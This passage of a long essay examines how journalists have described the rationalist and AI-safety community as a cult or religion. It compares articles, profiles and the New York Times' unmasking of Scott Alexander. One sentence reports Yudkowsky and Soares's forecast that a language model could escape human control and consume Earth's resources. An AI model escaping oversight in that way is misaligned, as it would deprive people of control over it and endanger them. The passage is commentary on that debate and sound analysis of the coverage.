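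- Duncan called the Zizians a splinter sect whose members "have been linked to six deaths". The summary says their theory came directly from rationalist doctrine and caused at least six killings.

Chinese readers therefore got a more sinister picture of the community and a much less urgent version of its warning. The summary also mentions one of the most literally religious statements in the dispute, which came from an opponent of AI safety. Peter Thiel, who once funded MIRI, has said that AI safety advocates, including Yudkowsky, belong to the legions of the Antichrist.

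Others did not distinguish between people as carefully as Duncan had. The podcast Better Offline, whose host Ed Zitron is scornful of the AI industry generally, titled an episode "Stopping The AI Safety Cult". In October Gyges made the "sex cult" charge against the whole field. Gyges's evidence includes a post by Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, who wrote that Yudkowsky and his associates were "so deep in their sex cult" that they had made it hard to take them seriously. But Roon also called Yudkowsky "one of the most powerful philosophers of this century" and said that he took him quite seriously, so even someone who uses the label can evidently treat the argument as a separate matter.

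Ball, a science writer, made a more sophisticated attempt to move the discussion away from the argument that AI could cause extinction. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in *Prospect*, he complained that journalists had shown little interest in where the extinction claims came from. He described Stephen Hawking's warnings as "prophecies" received with "guru-like gravitas", and argued that the real counter-argument "is not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing".

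Ball is right that interviewers were unprepared. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that odds of more than 10% were "not unreasonable", the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." But Ball's subheading calls extinction a story "imposed by the AI industry itself", and his examples of earlier warnings come from Hawking, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the two leaders of MIRI, none of whom ran an AI company. Critics who think 10% is much too high would help most by explaining why.

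### "The cult of Anthropic"

In November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Creative Good's *The cult* (2026) applied the label to the company, which had 5,300 employees. The newsletter starts with Sam Kriss's *New Yorker* profile of a Buddhist-inspired group in Vermont that wants to save the world from AI, and whose founder tells followers to cut off all contact with outsiders. A few lines later, it calls Anthropic a leading company of "the AI cult" because some people in Silicon Valley talk about a machine god. Nothing in the Anthropic case corresponds to the Vermont group's founder or the ban on contact with outsiders.

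D'Ancona's long essay in The New World came out five days later. He first sets out Anthropic's side. The founders have pledged 80% of their shares to good causes, and Amodei refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. D'Ancona then flatly rejects the flattering conclusion. He sees the company as a parable of "hubris presenting itself as morality", run by people who believe absolutely in their own rectitude.

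This is a serious charge, and Anthropic invites it by warning of a catastrophe while building the technology it warns about. But the charge is hypocrisy or recklessness, and people can be reckless without belonging to a cult in the scholars' sense, which would have to control its members' lives. His subheading says that the company and the pace of the technology bring an AI apocalypse "even closer". He therefore uses the religious language while taking the danger seriously, whereas Metz had used it to suggest that the danger was a matter of faith.

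| Writer | Kind of piece | Who belongs to the cult or religion | The complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metz, 2025 | Reported feature | Rationalists, with influence across the AI industry | They fear AI on faith |
| Duncan | Personal essay | The rationalist subculture and its alumni | They ask for trust without outside checks |
| Gyges | Newsletter | Yudkowsky's circle, with the rest of AI safety as cover | They influence policy |
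| Creative Good | Newsletter | People in the industry who revere AI | They worship "a word-guessing spreadsheet" |
| D’Ancona | Magazine essay | Anthropic | They are building something that could kill everyone |

The complaints in the last two rows can't both be right, because a spreadsheet that guesses words is no threat to humanity. That description of AI was also badly out of date by November 2026. Somebody who read all five pieces would come away with a strong sense that AI people are cultists but no consistent idea of what they have got wrong. Metz's is the only reported feature in the table. In autumn 2026 the word "cult" came mostly from essayists and newsletter writers, who don't need a second source to use it, while reporters covering the same events used "whistleblower" and "doomsayer".

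### Alexander's reply

Critics were also able to dispute the forecast without comparing it to a religion, as Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander did in a bad-tempered exchange about AI. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) accepts that AI has real dangers and argues that "doomerism" may be counterproductive. Quillette illustrated the letter with a nineteenth-century painting of civilisation collapsing into fire, but Pinker gave reasons why AI might be less dangerous than Alexander thinks. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable" and then set out to answer him.

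Nine days later Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, disputed a theory related to Ball's, that companies spread talk of extinction to raise their share prices or win favourable regulation. He cites a survey of mostly academic AI researchers, many of whom shared the worry. He also points to Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and says neither was affiliated with a major AI company, though Hinton had previously worked at Google. He notes that Yann LeCun, who shared their Turing Award and is not worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Several people have given up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in equity when he left OpenAI in 2024 without signing a promise not to criticise it.

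This rules out the simple version of the plot and also weakens the religion theory. Neither Hinton nor Bengio came out of the rationalist community, and neither needed its rituals, such as Solstice, to become afraid of AI. They and many of the researchers in the survey would be exceptions to any theory that explains fear of AI by the habits of a Berkeley subculture.

But Alexander was answering people who think the warnings are insincere, and the writers who call AI safety a cult mostly think they are all too sincere. Some of his evidence even helps those writers. To show that Amodei was worried before he had a company to promote, Alexander cites a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion of MIRI's strategy in which Amodei and Yudkowsky took part. Gyges could cite the same document to show how close Amodei was to Yudkowsky's circle. Christiano, whom Alexander also presents as independent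 of the AI companies, is on Metz's list of people influenced by the rationalists.

Counting worried experts also can't show whether they are right, and it reveals little about how well the field checks its own work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about extinction built their own intellectual world outside universities, and in doing so may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its faults. According to Huxiu's summary, Duncan's essay ends by proposing compulsory disclosure of conflicts of interest, independent replication of results and supervision by outsiders. Alexander's reply doesn't discuss these proposals.

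## Recurring devices: headlines, prophets, bodies, beds and money

Writers who call the community a cult or a religion disagree about who belongs to it, but they tend to describe it in the same way. Stories published ten years apart include a founder with a mission, a revered text, an odd house and a rich man who backs the community. Most of these details are true. The religious comparison sometimes helps to explain them, but writers sometimes use it instead of explaining them.

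### Eight stories side by side

Eight pieces are available in full. Two are long magazine features, one by Frank and the other Kahn's *The Happiness Code* (2016). SFist, a local news site, published *Debug my brain*, a rewrite of Kahn's article, the day hers appeared. The other five, all from 2025, are Read's newsletter on the Zizians, Metz's article on Lighthaven, The Nerd Reich's response to Metz, an essay in the British magazine New Humanist, and Religion News Service's *At Bay Area’s Secular Solstice, Rationalists grapple with AI doomsday*. The entries below are one reader's judgements. The sample is small and includes nothing from 2017 to 2024, so it can't show how common any device is in the coverage as a whole.

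| Piece | The word "cult" | Religious words | Bodies and clothes | Sex, housing, drugs | Argument about AI | Members' side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank, 2015 | Not used | "acolytes", "eschatologist" | Many | A shared mansion | Explained | At length |
| Kahn, 2016 | Writer's own "cultish", in the text | "messianic", "savior" | Many | Polyamory, shared houses | Given, but garbled | Answers her doubts |
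| SFist, 2016 | Not in the text, which has Scientology | "a dash of religion" | A shirtless programmer | Polyamory, shared houses | Not given | Only Kahn's quotations |
| Read, 2025 | Writer's own, from the introduction on | "godlike", "New Age" | Few | Polyamory, psychedelics | Conclusion only | Only old posts |
| Metz, 2025 | Quoted, in the text | "temple", "near-religious" | Almost none | Polyamory, group houses | Conclusion only | Members speak, but not about the charge |
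| The Nerd Reich, 2025 | Writer's own, in headline and text | "End Times religion", "heretical" | Bankman-Fried's prison photograph | Group houses | Not given | None |
| New Humanist, 2025 | Writer's own, in a subheading and the text | "digital god" | Almost none | Houseboats, trailers | Dismissed, not explained | One journalist close to the community |
| Religion News Service, 2025 | Not used | "sacred", "pilgrimage", mostly quoted | Santa hats, puffer jackets | None | Conclusion only | Several members |

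Four of the eight writers mention polyamory. Only Frank explains how a machine with no ill will could kill people.

The writers who attended events used the word "cult" least. Frank and the Religion News Service reporter didn't use it at all, and Kahn applied it to particular conditions at a workshop. The three writers who used it most freely in their own voice relied largely on other people's writing. Meeting people may make a writer more careful with the word, or writers who have already decided to use it may see less need to attend events.

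### Who writes the headline

At most newspapers and magazines, an editor writes the headline, usually without having met the people in the story. A headline has room for a strong noun but rarely for who used it or about whom. Many people see only the headline, so a label that the reporter qualified or quoted can reach them as plain fact. Frank therefore had a fair defence when he said he hadn't written his own headlines, though newsletter writers usually can't say the same.

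Writers often use a harsher word when they retell someone else's story. Rushkoff (2018), in *The Anti-Human Religion of Silicon Valley*, traced the outlook of the big technology companies to American and Soviet New Age thinkers who met in the 1980s. When Mind Matters discussed the essay five months later, its headline changed "religion" to "cult". A headline can also be milder than its article. Kahn's article has a cheerful title but uses "cultish" deep in the text.

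SFist's rewrite of Kahn's article changed its emphasis, as a headline can. It kept the mattresses, the shirtless man and Yudkowsky's grandest quotations, but left out Kahn's report that she felt more productive afterwards and that most of the participants she emailed had a similar experience. It also added a comparison with Scientology and mentioned a fine unrelated to CFAR, the $2 million that one participant's employer, a maker of brain-training games, had to pay over unfounded health claims.

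Readers can also attribute a quoted label to the writer. A summary posted online in October 2025 reports that Metz "describes the Rationalists as a cult-like group" who expect AI to become a sort of god. In the article, only the chaplain Greg Epstein used the word "cult", and nobody mentioned a god. This was one reader's mistake, but it is understandable after a headline about a "techno-religion" and two uses of "temple". Metz's choice of experts also suggested a religion, since the three outsiders he quoted were an anthropologist, a theologian and a chaplain.

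### The prophet and his books

Yudkowsky is easy to compare to a prophet. At the end of his interview with Frank, he suggested turning the recorder back on so he could add that his project was "the New Enlightenment". Epstein has called him "a kind of prophetic hero", and SFist's writer called him "The Master in all of this".

There is some truth to this. Kahn asked people at the workshop why a group of rationalists shared such unusual views about cryonics and the end of the world. They tended to credit the mind-expanding effects of rational thought, but many acknowledged that the real reason was CFAR's connection to Yudkowsky. They had no wish to embarrass him, so their answer is useful evidence that his opinions had spread partly because of who he was.

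Calling Yudkowsky a "prophet" obscures how freely people around him disagreed with him or found fault with him. Julia Galef told Kahn that CFAR had designed its curriculum without consulting Yudkowsky. Michael Smith, her co-founder, said that Newton was a jerk, "but that doesn't affect physics." In the 2012 thread on the *Observer* story, *Article about LW faith hope and singularity*, one user told Yudkowsky's defenders that a man whose job involved ethics should "tone down the publicly-available dating profile". Another was "seriously disappointed and worried" that it was still public. A reporter who wants to know whether he leads a cult could ask whether people lose friends or work for saying such things.

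Journalists present his writing as the community's scripture. Many members do know the same texts, and the Harry Potter novel does bring people in. A quarter of the people in the survey Frank cited had found LessWrong through it. Sonia Joseph, who started reading the novel at 14, told Metz that it could reach "a gay kid in Kansas who is getting no support from religion". She too was describing it as a substitute for a church, at least for lonely people.

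Believers are supposed to defer to scripture, but LessWrong publishes readers' objections directly beneath the essays. The Tuesday reading group that reminded Metz of Bible study also has a broader syllabus than he suggests. M-A Chronicle, a high-school newspaper, reported that the required reading for 28 October 2025 was a guide to interior decorating. Members also joke that the novel is addictive. At the CFAR party Frank attended, a note by the beer read "slightly addictive", and one above a stack of copies of the novel read "very addictive".

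### The solstice as a scene

At the winter solstice gathering, a reporter can find darkness, a choir and an audience full of AI researchers. Metz used the 2024 event near the end of his article, quoting a hopeful song about technology and then Ozy Brennan's warning that if people fail, "100 percent of the children will die".

The fullest account of any of these evenings is Religion News Service's report on the one in December 2025. The organisers handed out strings of battery-powered fairy lights in the lobby. As the speeches grew darker, the chandeliers dimmed a notch at a time. One speaker described having a dead friend's body frozen. After Raymond Arnold's speech about not making it, the songs turned defiant and the lights gradually came back up.

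Most of the religious language came from participants. Anna Tchetchetkine, who works in policy at Google and helps direct the choir, said the event felt "like something sacred to me, in a way". A LessWrong user called it the most "Church Service shaped thing" they had seen outside a church. "Liturgy" is a fair word for this, and members make that comparison more readily than any other religious one.

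It can still mislead, because it suggests that everyone in the hall professed the same beliefs. Tchetchetkine said she was "not as doomy as Ray", though she found the danger plausible. In feedback afterwards, a small minority said the focus on AI had alienated or annoyed them. Arnold thought it had been important to do once but wouldn't be healthy every year.

The comparison also tends to leave out the jokes. The evening began with "Always Look on the Bright Side of Life", from a Monty Python film about a man whom crowds mistake for the messiah. Yudkowsky, the supposed prophet, was one of several speakers, and came up from the audience to speak briefly. "Going insane because the world is ending is a skill issue," he told them. An earlier script, Secular Solstice's *Introduction (Bay 2022)* (2022), made fun of apocalyptic warnings in general, with the complaint that for 5,012 years winter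 "has been faking us out with sham apocalypses".

Duncan retold the 2025 evening nine months later in more religious terms. He called the speeches "liturgical readings" and the holiday the community's "principal feast day", and he left Monty Python out of his account of the ceremony. The retelling makes the attendees seem more solemn than they were, though nothing in it is invented.

A practising Christian who lives in a rationalist group house and works at an AI safety office went to a Berkeley solstice because about five people wanted to know what a churchgoer would think of it. The visitor's post, *General Thoughts on Secular Solstice*, calls the event a "service" and rejects its overarching story. So at least one group house accepts a resident with a different religion.

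### Bodies, beds and buildings

Frank described bodies closely. He wrote that Yudkowsky's "heavy body seemed slightly alien to him", that Michael Vassar's eyelid twitched, and that a mathematics student wore socks with sandals. He apparently wrote about everyone this way. He found the ideas of Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum, more hopeful, but still described his "jug ears" and "expanse of acned forehead". Kahn similarly called Anna Salamon "muppety".

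Feature writers use details like these to help readers picture people, but the details also make it tempting to judge a forecast by the forecaster's appearance. SFist's version of Kahn's article included the shirtless programmer but not Kahn's explanation of why Yudkowsky feared AI.

Polyamory plays two roles in the coverage. In *Time*'s investigation, it mattered because women said that men with power over their careers had used it to press them for sex. In the four pieces in the table that mention it, it mainly makes people seem odd. Kahn listed it with cryonics as a reason the atmosphere was "just a little strange". Read joked in a footnote that rationalists' approach to thinking and life makes them "unbelievably prolix, wall-eyed, and tedious writers, and also polyamorous", though polyamory has no connection to the argument about why people join cults.

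Lighthaven most clearly shows how journalists' comparisons can change while their subject stays the same. Frank attended a CFAR workshop there in 2013, when it was the Rose Garden Inn in Berkeley, and noticed the red-and-green colour scheme and the brocade. Lightcone later bought the inn and turned it into Lighthaven. In 2025, Metz called the property a temple. The Nerd Reich called it a compound, though its writer recalled that it used to be a cheap hotel and that he had stayed there. It also compared the property to the settlements of Jim Jones and the Manson Family, who "also favored eschatology and real estate".

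"Compound" suggests that people live behind the gate under somebody's control. Some people do stay at Lighthaven, including Joseph, who spent a summer there on a training programme, but it mainly hosts conferences. A longtime member told Metz that some people liken it to a college campus. The gate and the refusal to let the *Times* look around made "compound" somewhat more plausible. The word would have suited Leverage better, since its leaders controlled many employees' housing.

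### Tithes and billionaires

None of the eight writers compared donations to tithes, although effective altruists ask people to pledge a tenth of their income. The amount is the same, but the comparison would be misleading because a tithe supports the giver's own church, while a malaria charity isn't part of the movement. It fits better when effective altruists fund one another.

Even d'Ancona, whose headline calls Anthropic a cult, gave its founders and employees credit for their giving before rejecting the company's claim to virtue. He reported that employees had pledged half their equity, in addition to the founders' larger pledges. Together with the company's own contributions, these pledges were worth $390 billion at the opening share price.

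Most of the articles mention a wealthy funder. Peter Thiel appears in all three of the older pieces in the table, and Sam Bankman-Fried in three of the five from 2025. Both are relevant, because reporters can check what their money paid for and whether it changed anyone's priorities, but articles often name the funder without doing that checking. The Nerd Reich ran a photograph of Bankman-Fried in prison at the top and called him one of the movement's "most prominent leaders and funders", whereas Metz had called him only a financial backer.

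The billionaires also fit poorly with the rest of the cult story, in which followers usually give their savings to a leader. CFAR did charge a lot for its workshops, but Kahn reported that Jaan Tallinn was paying for mathematics and science students to attend. Patrons did not always take much interest, either. When Frank met Vassar, he was hoping to embarrass Thiel for having invested no more than $500,000 in Vassar's own company.

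### Older stories about new religions

Most of these devices are older than coverage of the rationalists. In *Cult Controversies* (1985), the sociologist James Beckford described what he called the "negative summary event" in reporting on new religious movements. A journalist with a new but minor story about a group adds a few lines on its worst past scandals, which keeps the larger controversy alive. Metz's article has a paragraph of this kind, covering harassment claims, race science and Bankman-Fried's fraud, and The Nerd Reich reprinted it. Such a paragraph can still be fair, because a reporter introducing the community to new readers would be wrong to leave those things out.

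The other comparisons draw on Californian history. Read named Scientology, est and the Manson Family as rationalism's real predecessors. SFist advised readers to save their money for the Esalen Institute, a retreat on the coast, because "at least that place is cool".

Writers have used the same devices on the community's opponents. In *Vibe-coding Religion*, Bianchi found a god, a devil and a list of saints in Marc Andreessen's pro-technology manifesto. Technologists may be such attractive subjects because of the contrast, since programmers singing by candlelight make a better scene than churchgoers doing the same. The Immanent Frame's *The future of the religious past* (2026) notes that scholars have studied new religious movements since the 1960s, yet calls the rise of a techno-religion in Silicon Valley "counterintuitive".

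Journalists' habit of not asking whether a group's beliefs are true does more damage in stories about the rationalists than it did in older cult stories. A reporter covering the Unification Church could skip the question of whether Sun Myung Moon was the messiah without leaving outsiders less informed about their own lives. But the rationalists' central belief is a forecast about machines that companies are now building, and if it is right, it affects the readers too.

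## What sympathetic and mixed profiles do differently

Some reporters did ask whether the rationalists' forecast was true. From 2015 on, they wrote several long profiles and a book that portray the rationalists as odd, clever and possibly right. The best-known articles all appeared in the *New Yorker*, which gives its writers far more time and space than a newspaper can.

### Checking the forecast

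Raffi Khatchadourian's "The Doomsday Invention", a profile of Nick Bostrom, came out in November 2015, two months before Kahn's article on CFAR. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* had brought the danger from AI to a wide audience. Khatchadourian spent time with Bostrom at his institute in Oxford and followed him to a meeting at the Royal Society in London, where Geoffrey Hinton was a guest. Hinton thought human-level AI was more than fifty years away, and expected governments to use the technology to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why, in that case, he was doing the research, Hinton admitted that he found the prospect of discovery too tempting.

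This exchange gave readers both an expert's doubt about the timing and a reason to worry that didn't come from Bostrom. It remains relevant because Hinton later shortened his estimate and left Google to warn people. Khatchadourian also reported that Bostrom doesn't like science fiction, though his critics often accuse him of believing in it.

Tom Chivers, a British science writer with a philosophy degree, took longer. In a 2022 podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Are you a wamb or a nerd?*, he recalls reviewing Bostrom's book for the *Telegraph*. Paul Crowley, an engineer at Google, emailed him to say the review was "not dreadful" and to suggest some reading. Over the next couple of years, Chivers worked through the Sequences and the archive of Slate Star Codex. He then got a book contract, flew to California and rented a room above a Berkeley nightclub while he tried to persuade people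 to talk.

While doing the interviews, Chivers introduced himself under his real name on the blog's Reddit forum and invited questions. One user warned that the book would be a hatchet job. Scott Alexander, who had spoken to Chivers, offered to bet the user $1,000, payable to charity, that it wouldn't be. According to Chivers, the user conceded a couple of years later.

Tom Chivers's *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019) takes its title from Yudkowsky's remark that an AI needn't hate people to use their atoms for something else. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Book Review*, called it nearly the only outsider's study to ask whether the ideas were true or false, instead of rating them "from quirky to offensive". A long-time community member, in a LessWrong *Book review*, thought Chivers had covered almost all of the case that a layperson could follow. The main gap was that he only hinted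 at why other AI systems couldn't stop a dangerous one. This is a large gap, because one of the first objections a sceptical reader would raise is that they could.

Marginal Revolution's *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019) also quotes Chivers's conclusion. He didn't think AI was "definitely going to destroy humanity", but he thought the chance was too large to ignore. He added that people might one day decide that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had saved the world. Readers may find this too generous, but they can dispute it using evidence about AI, which they can't do with the word "temple".

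### Dinner at Katja Grace's

*Among the AI Doomsayers* (Marantz, 2024) covers much the same social world as the hostile pieces, including the group houses, the shared child-rearing and the private vocabulary. It opens in the Berkeley apartment of Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, a small research group known for its surveys of AI experts. On an afternoon in November 2023, she was making dinner for six, with the steps broken down on a whiteboard. The guests included Crowley, a quantum-computing expert, a former OpenAI researcher and Josh Rosenberg, who heads an institute that studies forecasting. They talked on her sofa until midnight.

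During the evening, Crowley summed up the worry about AI by saying that people are building machines that might become much smarter than they are, and that this seems dangerous. Rosenberg asked whether intelligence was dangerous in itself. Grace observed that elephants haven't wiped out mice. Crowley put the chance of catastrophe above 80%, while Grace would say only that it was between 10% and 90%.

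Marantz's account of the conversation showed how members handle doubt, which most of the coverage leaves out. People in the room raised objections, and nobody treated them as disloyal. Metz's readers, in contrast, could easily have assumed that every rationalist was equally sure of the danger.

Marantz also interviewed Yudkowsky and included the views of the effective accelerationists, who regard the worry about AI as a kind of hysteria. He left open whether the scene was a cult, writing that it might or might not be a delusional bubble and that everyone would find out within a few years. That makes the judgement depend on what happens with AI, but a group can be right about AI and still treat its members badly.

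The article was less friendly when it covered money. Marantz reported that when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, the head of the foundation shared a house with Paul Christiano and was engaged to Daniela Amodei, both of whom worked at OpenAI then or later. An employee of another group that the foundation supported told him that people had laughed at a question about its conflict-of-interest policy. Marantz made this criticism without the religious vocabulary that Duncan used for a similar complaint in 2026.

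Covarrubias (2024) called Marantz's article "surprisingly good" and "honest, balanced, and even funny" in an EA Forum post that shares its title, *Among the A.I. Doomsayers*. He thought it put AI safety in a good light without taking a position. Crowley was less happy with the article and published a response. According to Covarrubias, Crowley mostly objected that Marantz had focused on the people he interviewed instead of the ideas they were discussing.

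Crowley had a point. His two steps leave out the part of the argument that critics dispute most often, the explanation of why a very capable machine would harm people. One reader's blog post, *New Yorker article on AI debate* (2024), opens by describing the article as a guide to a subculture's factions and their names. This is thin evidence, but it suggests that at least one reader mainly remembered the labels. However, the magazine had commissioned a piece about people, and the two-step version was Crowley's own.

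### What they did with the word "cult"

Gideon Lewis-Kraus profiled William MacAskill in the *New Yorker* in August 2022, two years after writing about Slate Star Codex. In the profile, headlined "The Reluctant Prophet of Effective Altruism", he raised the cult accusation himself but presented it as an outsider's impression, alongside the members' own view. "From the outside, E.A. could look like a chipper doomsday cult," he wrote, and then said that its members felt they were only working out how to divide limited resources.

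He was less convincing on motive. He wrote that, with the news so awful, he could see the comfort of taking refuge in "millenarianism", the expectation of a coming age that will transform everything. One effective altruist replied that this was "literally backwards", because thinking about extinction was much harder emotionally than thinking about terrible but limited events. People probably differ on this, and we can't tell from a profile of one man which reaction is more common.

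Chivers included interviewees who called the community a cult. A Goodreads reader quotes Andrew Sabisky's "it's a sex cult" and David Gerard's "it's a money-spinning cult", and considers both poor arguments. Wood (2019), in *Superintelligence, Rationality, and the Race to Save the World*, found that Chivers tackled the controversies over the community's methods and lifestyles "head-on". Seven years later Gyges used "it's a sex cult" as a headline and opened by describing "a sex cult started by a fan fiction author". The accusation had hardly changed, but Chivers had told his readers who was making it and given them a book's worth of other material to compare it with.

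Brennan wrote "wildly dysfunctional" instead of "cult" to avoid getting stuck on definitions, though the magazine's title for the piece still included "Cults". Brennan also laid some of the blame on the community's marketing, arguing that the Sequences implicitly promise readers an art of thinking that will solve their problems, which attracts people who have a lot of problems. That criticism is more useful than the label because the community could act on it.

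A writer can avoid the word "cult" and still get rationalist ideas wrong. Delight Springs' *Rationalists* (2026) quotes an essay called "Child's Play", which introduces Alexander as a leader of what is, depending on whom you ask, an intellectual movement, a subculture or "a small network of friend groups and polycules". That fairly summarizes a real disagreement. But the essay then wrongly says rationalists think you must abandon all existing ways of acquiring knowledge and start again with Bayes's theorem, a formula for calculating conditional probabilities. Yudkowsky's Sequences borrow heavily from published psychology, and he didn't tell readers to throw it out.

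### The same houses and the same people

The sympathetic writers differ from the others more in how they reported than in how long they spent with their subjects. Frank spent about nine months on his report for *Harper's*, probably more than some of the *New Yorker* writers spent with their subjects. Khatchadourian took Bostrom's argument to scientists who might reject it, and Chivers read the material before he met the people. Aaronson says Chivers kept raising objections that would have been fatal to the rationalists' worldview if they held up, and that the rationalists enjoyed it.

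These writers didn't do much better at finding ordinary members. Grace's guests included a former OpenAI researcher and the head of a forecasting institute, who are hardly typical LessWrong readers. The Goodreads reader complained that Chivers "overemphasises Yudkowsky", who, according to Aaronson, would only answer technical questions, over Skype. The same reader noted that the book mentions someone called Grace only once, in passing. This was probably Katja Grace, who became Marantz's main character five years later. If so, the difference shows how much a portrait of the community depends on who gives the reporter access.

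Crowley appears in both Chivers's book and Marantz's account of Grace's dinner. He wrote to Chivers before the book existed and makes a forecast in it about Chivers's children, and he was the first dinner guest Marantz described. An introduction from someone like him saves a reporter months but mostly leads to his friends. Chivers was aware of this problem. On the podcast, he described concentric circles around the Berkeley group houses and said most people who had read Slate Star Codex a few times wouldn't call themselves rationalists.

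Sympathetic writers also included the colourful details. Chivers included polyamory because it was "a real thing about the community". Marantz mentioned Yudkowsky's fedora and petulant manner when introducing him. Transformer's *Plz Don’t Kill Us* is set at Lighthaven, during a training camp for influencers who want to warn people about AI. It describes a woman in silver face paint, a days-old wedding cake, a firepit and the press badge the reporter makes from construction paper and glitter glue. Metz called the same property a temple, while *Plz Don’t Kill Us* calls it the rationalists' "clubhouse", where "cool women" are rare. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, used to run communications for the Centre for Effective Altruism, so its reporters may have found the place less strange to begin with.

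The other recent pieces tend to start from the technology or the forecast. In September 2025, Semafor's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* described how Yudkowsky and Soares expect a language model to escape human control and use up the Earth's resources. It then raised a policy objection that the two men can answer, criticising them for leaving "no room for nuance or compromise", since they reject even building the technology more slowly.

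Lewis-Kraus published a long profile of Anthropic in February 2026. The Irish Times' *The inconvenient truth about artificial intelligence* (2026) retells a scene from it in which Joshua Batson, a mathematician at the company, describes new employees' reaction after two weeks around Claude: "Oh shit, I had no idea." The columnist thought this was the right response to the evidence about AI. But the recruits' amazement has the same weakness as the enthusiasm at a CFAR workshop, because both come from people who chose to be there.

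### Too gentle?

Aaronson predicted that critics would call Chivers "a closet rationalist". Aaronson was hardly a neutral judge, because the book takes his side in a quarrel with feminist bloggers, and he had grown closer to the community partly because its members defended him in that quarrel. Some evidence supports the charge. Chivers used an exercise taught by CFAR to sort out his conflicting feelings about AI, and assured readers that it only sounded "mystical and self-helpy". He was using one of the community's own techniques to help decide whether its central belief was right, but he disclosed this, so readers can allow for it.

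A more general problem is that profiles can serve as publicity for their subjects. Crary (2023), a philosopher critical of effective altruism, observes that MacAskill's 2022 book arrived with "a blitz of largely positive media attention", and counts the *New Yorker* profile as part of it. Authors with a book to sell are much easier to interview, and their organisations share the profiles they like. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute announced Khatchadourian's article on its website, and Conn (2015), in *From The New Yorker*, recommended it on behalf of another institute that Bostrom advised. The Center for AI Safety lists Marantz's article on its own site. Subjects may approve of a profile because it is accurate, or only because it did them no harm.

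The MacAskill profile appeared three months before FTX collapsed, and Lewis-Kraus didn't discover the fraud, but he wasn't credulous. He quoted the researcher Carla Zoe Cremer complaining that everyone suddenly had to listen to Sam Bankman-Fried on public policy "because he’s the one with all the money". Another source was uneasy about the "Ponzi-ishness" of spending so much on recruiting more effective altruists. Dissenters warned Lewis-Kraus that the leaders would say anything in public to maximise their impact, and he wondered in print whether MacAskill had taken him swimming in a freezing lake to make an impression.

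These doubts were about a donor's influence and would not have told a reader that the money was stolen. Harsher coverage didn't reveal the theft either. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022), published less than four weeks before FTX filed for bankruptcy, objected to how Bankman-Fried's fund spent its money, with millions going to "theoretical menaces ripped from the pages of science fiction". The first big break came from the trade site CoinDesk, which had obtained a leaked balance sheet. A year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried, and New Statesman (2023) asked how much MacAskill knew, which nobody had known to ask in the summer of 2022. MacAskill had by then admitted that he hadn't heeded concerns that people could misuse his ideas.

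The profiles' omission of sexual misconduct is harder to excuse, because people inside the movement already knew about complaints. Julia Wise, who handled them for the Centre for Effective Altruism, appears in the MacAskill profile, which came out six months before *Time*'s investigation. Similarly, the accounts of Leverage and of the breakdowns around MIRI came from former members in 2021, and a racist email that Bostrom sent to a mailing list in the 1990s became widely known only in 2023, when he apologised for it.

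Sympathy alone doesn't explain these omissions, since Brennan and Laurenson both had close friends in the groups they investigated and still reported serious harm. They sought out people who had been hurt or had left, whereas a profile writer usually meets people who are on good terms with the subject.

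## The New York Times, Scott Alexander and the loss of trust

In June 2020 Cade Metz of the *New York Times* was preparing an article on Slate Star Codex, the blog that a psychiatrist wrote as Scott Alexander, and he too was interviewing mostly people who liked his subject. According to Alexander (2020), Metz told him that it would be a "mostly positive piece", partly about how early the blog had taken the coronavirus seriously. The article that the newspaper published eight months later was much less friendly. It did more to convince members of the community that reporters were dangerous than most of the stories that used the word "cult", though it didn't rely on that word itself.

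### The deletion

"Scott Alexander" is his real first and middle names. Metz had found his surname and said he would print it. On 23 June Alexander deleted all 1,557 posts on his blog and put up a protest in their place. He accused the newspaper of planning to "doxx" him, meaning to publish his identity against his will.

About 513,000 people read Alexander's protest. A petition, *DontDoxScottAlexander.com*, asked the editors only to respect his request not to publish his full name, and the investor Paul Graham and the psychologist Steven Pinker signed early. Aaronson quickly sided with Alexander in *Pseudonymity as a trivial concession to genius*. By Alexander's account, so many subscribers cancelled that the newspaper's customer service staff began asking callers, "Is this about that blog thing?"

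In July, Lewis-Kraus's *Slate Star Codex and Silicon Valley's War Against the Media* (2020) told the story in the *New Yorker* as part of a wider fight between the technology industry and the press. The article left out Alexander's surname. Friedman's *New Yorker Article on the Slate Star Codex Controversy* called it "reasonably fair" and critical mostly of how some people in Silicon Valley had overreacted.

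In September, Alexander said in an update carried by the SSC Podcast (2020) that he had heard nothing from the *Times*, although it had recently asked an acquaintance of his for another interview. People were posting his surname on Twitter to harass him. He left his clinic, which strangers had been phoning to get him fired, and in January 2021 he started blogging again as Scott Siskind. He believed the newspaper had dropped the article, but it appeared on 13 February under the headline "Silicon Valley's Safe Space".

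### Should the newspaper have used his name?

Metz gave the newspaper's side to ZMD in March 2024, in *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*. He argued that Alexander's influence made him worth writing about, and that the *Times* withholds facts about such people only for a very good reason, such as real danger. Metz had found the surname in less than five minutes, and he thought a newspaper that leaves out the obvious "ceases to serve its purpose". Other journalists wrote to Alexander to explain that reporting means revealing things people would rather keep private, and to remind him that he had some important readers.

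Alexander's reasons were partly professional. Psychiatrists try to reveal little about themselves to their patients, who shouldn't be regularly reading their doctor's opinions. He also had cause to worry about employers. Years earlier, an interviewer for a training post had found a blog he wrote under his full name and asked whether it was irresponsible, and he got no post that year. He had received death threats as well. Other bloggers told him they had deleted their own sites out of fear, and one reader pointed him to Richard Horton, a British police officer who had to delete a prize-winning blog after the London *Times* revealed his identity.

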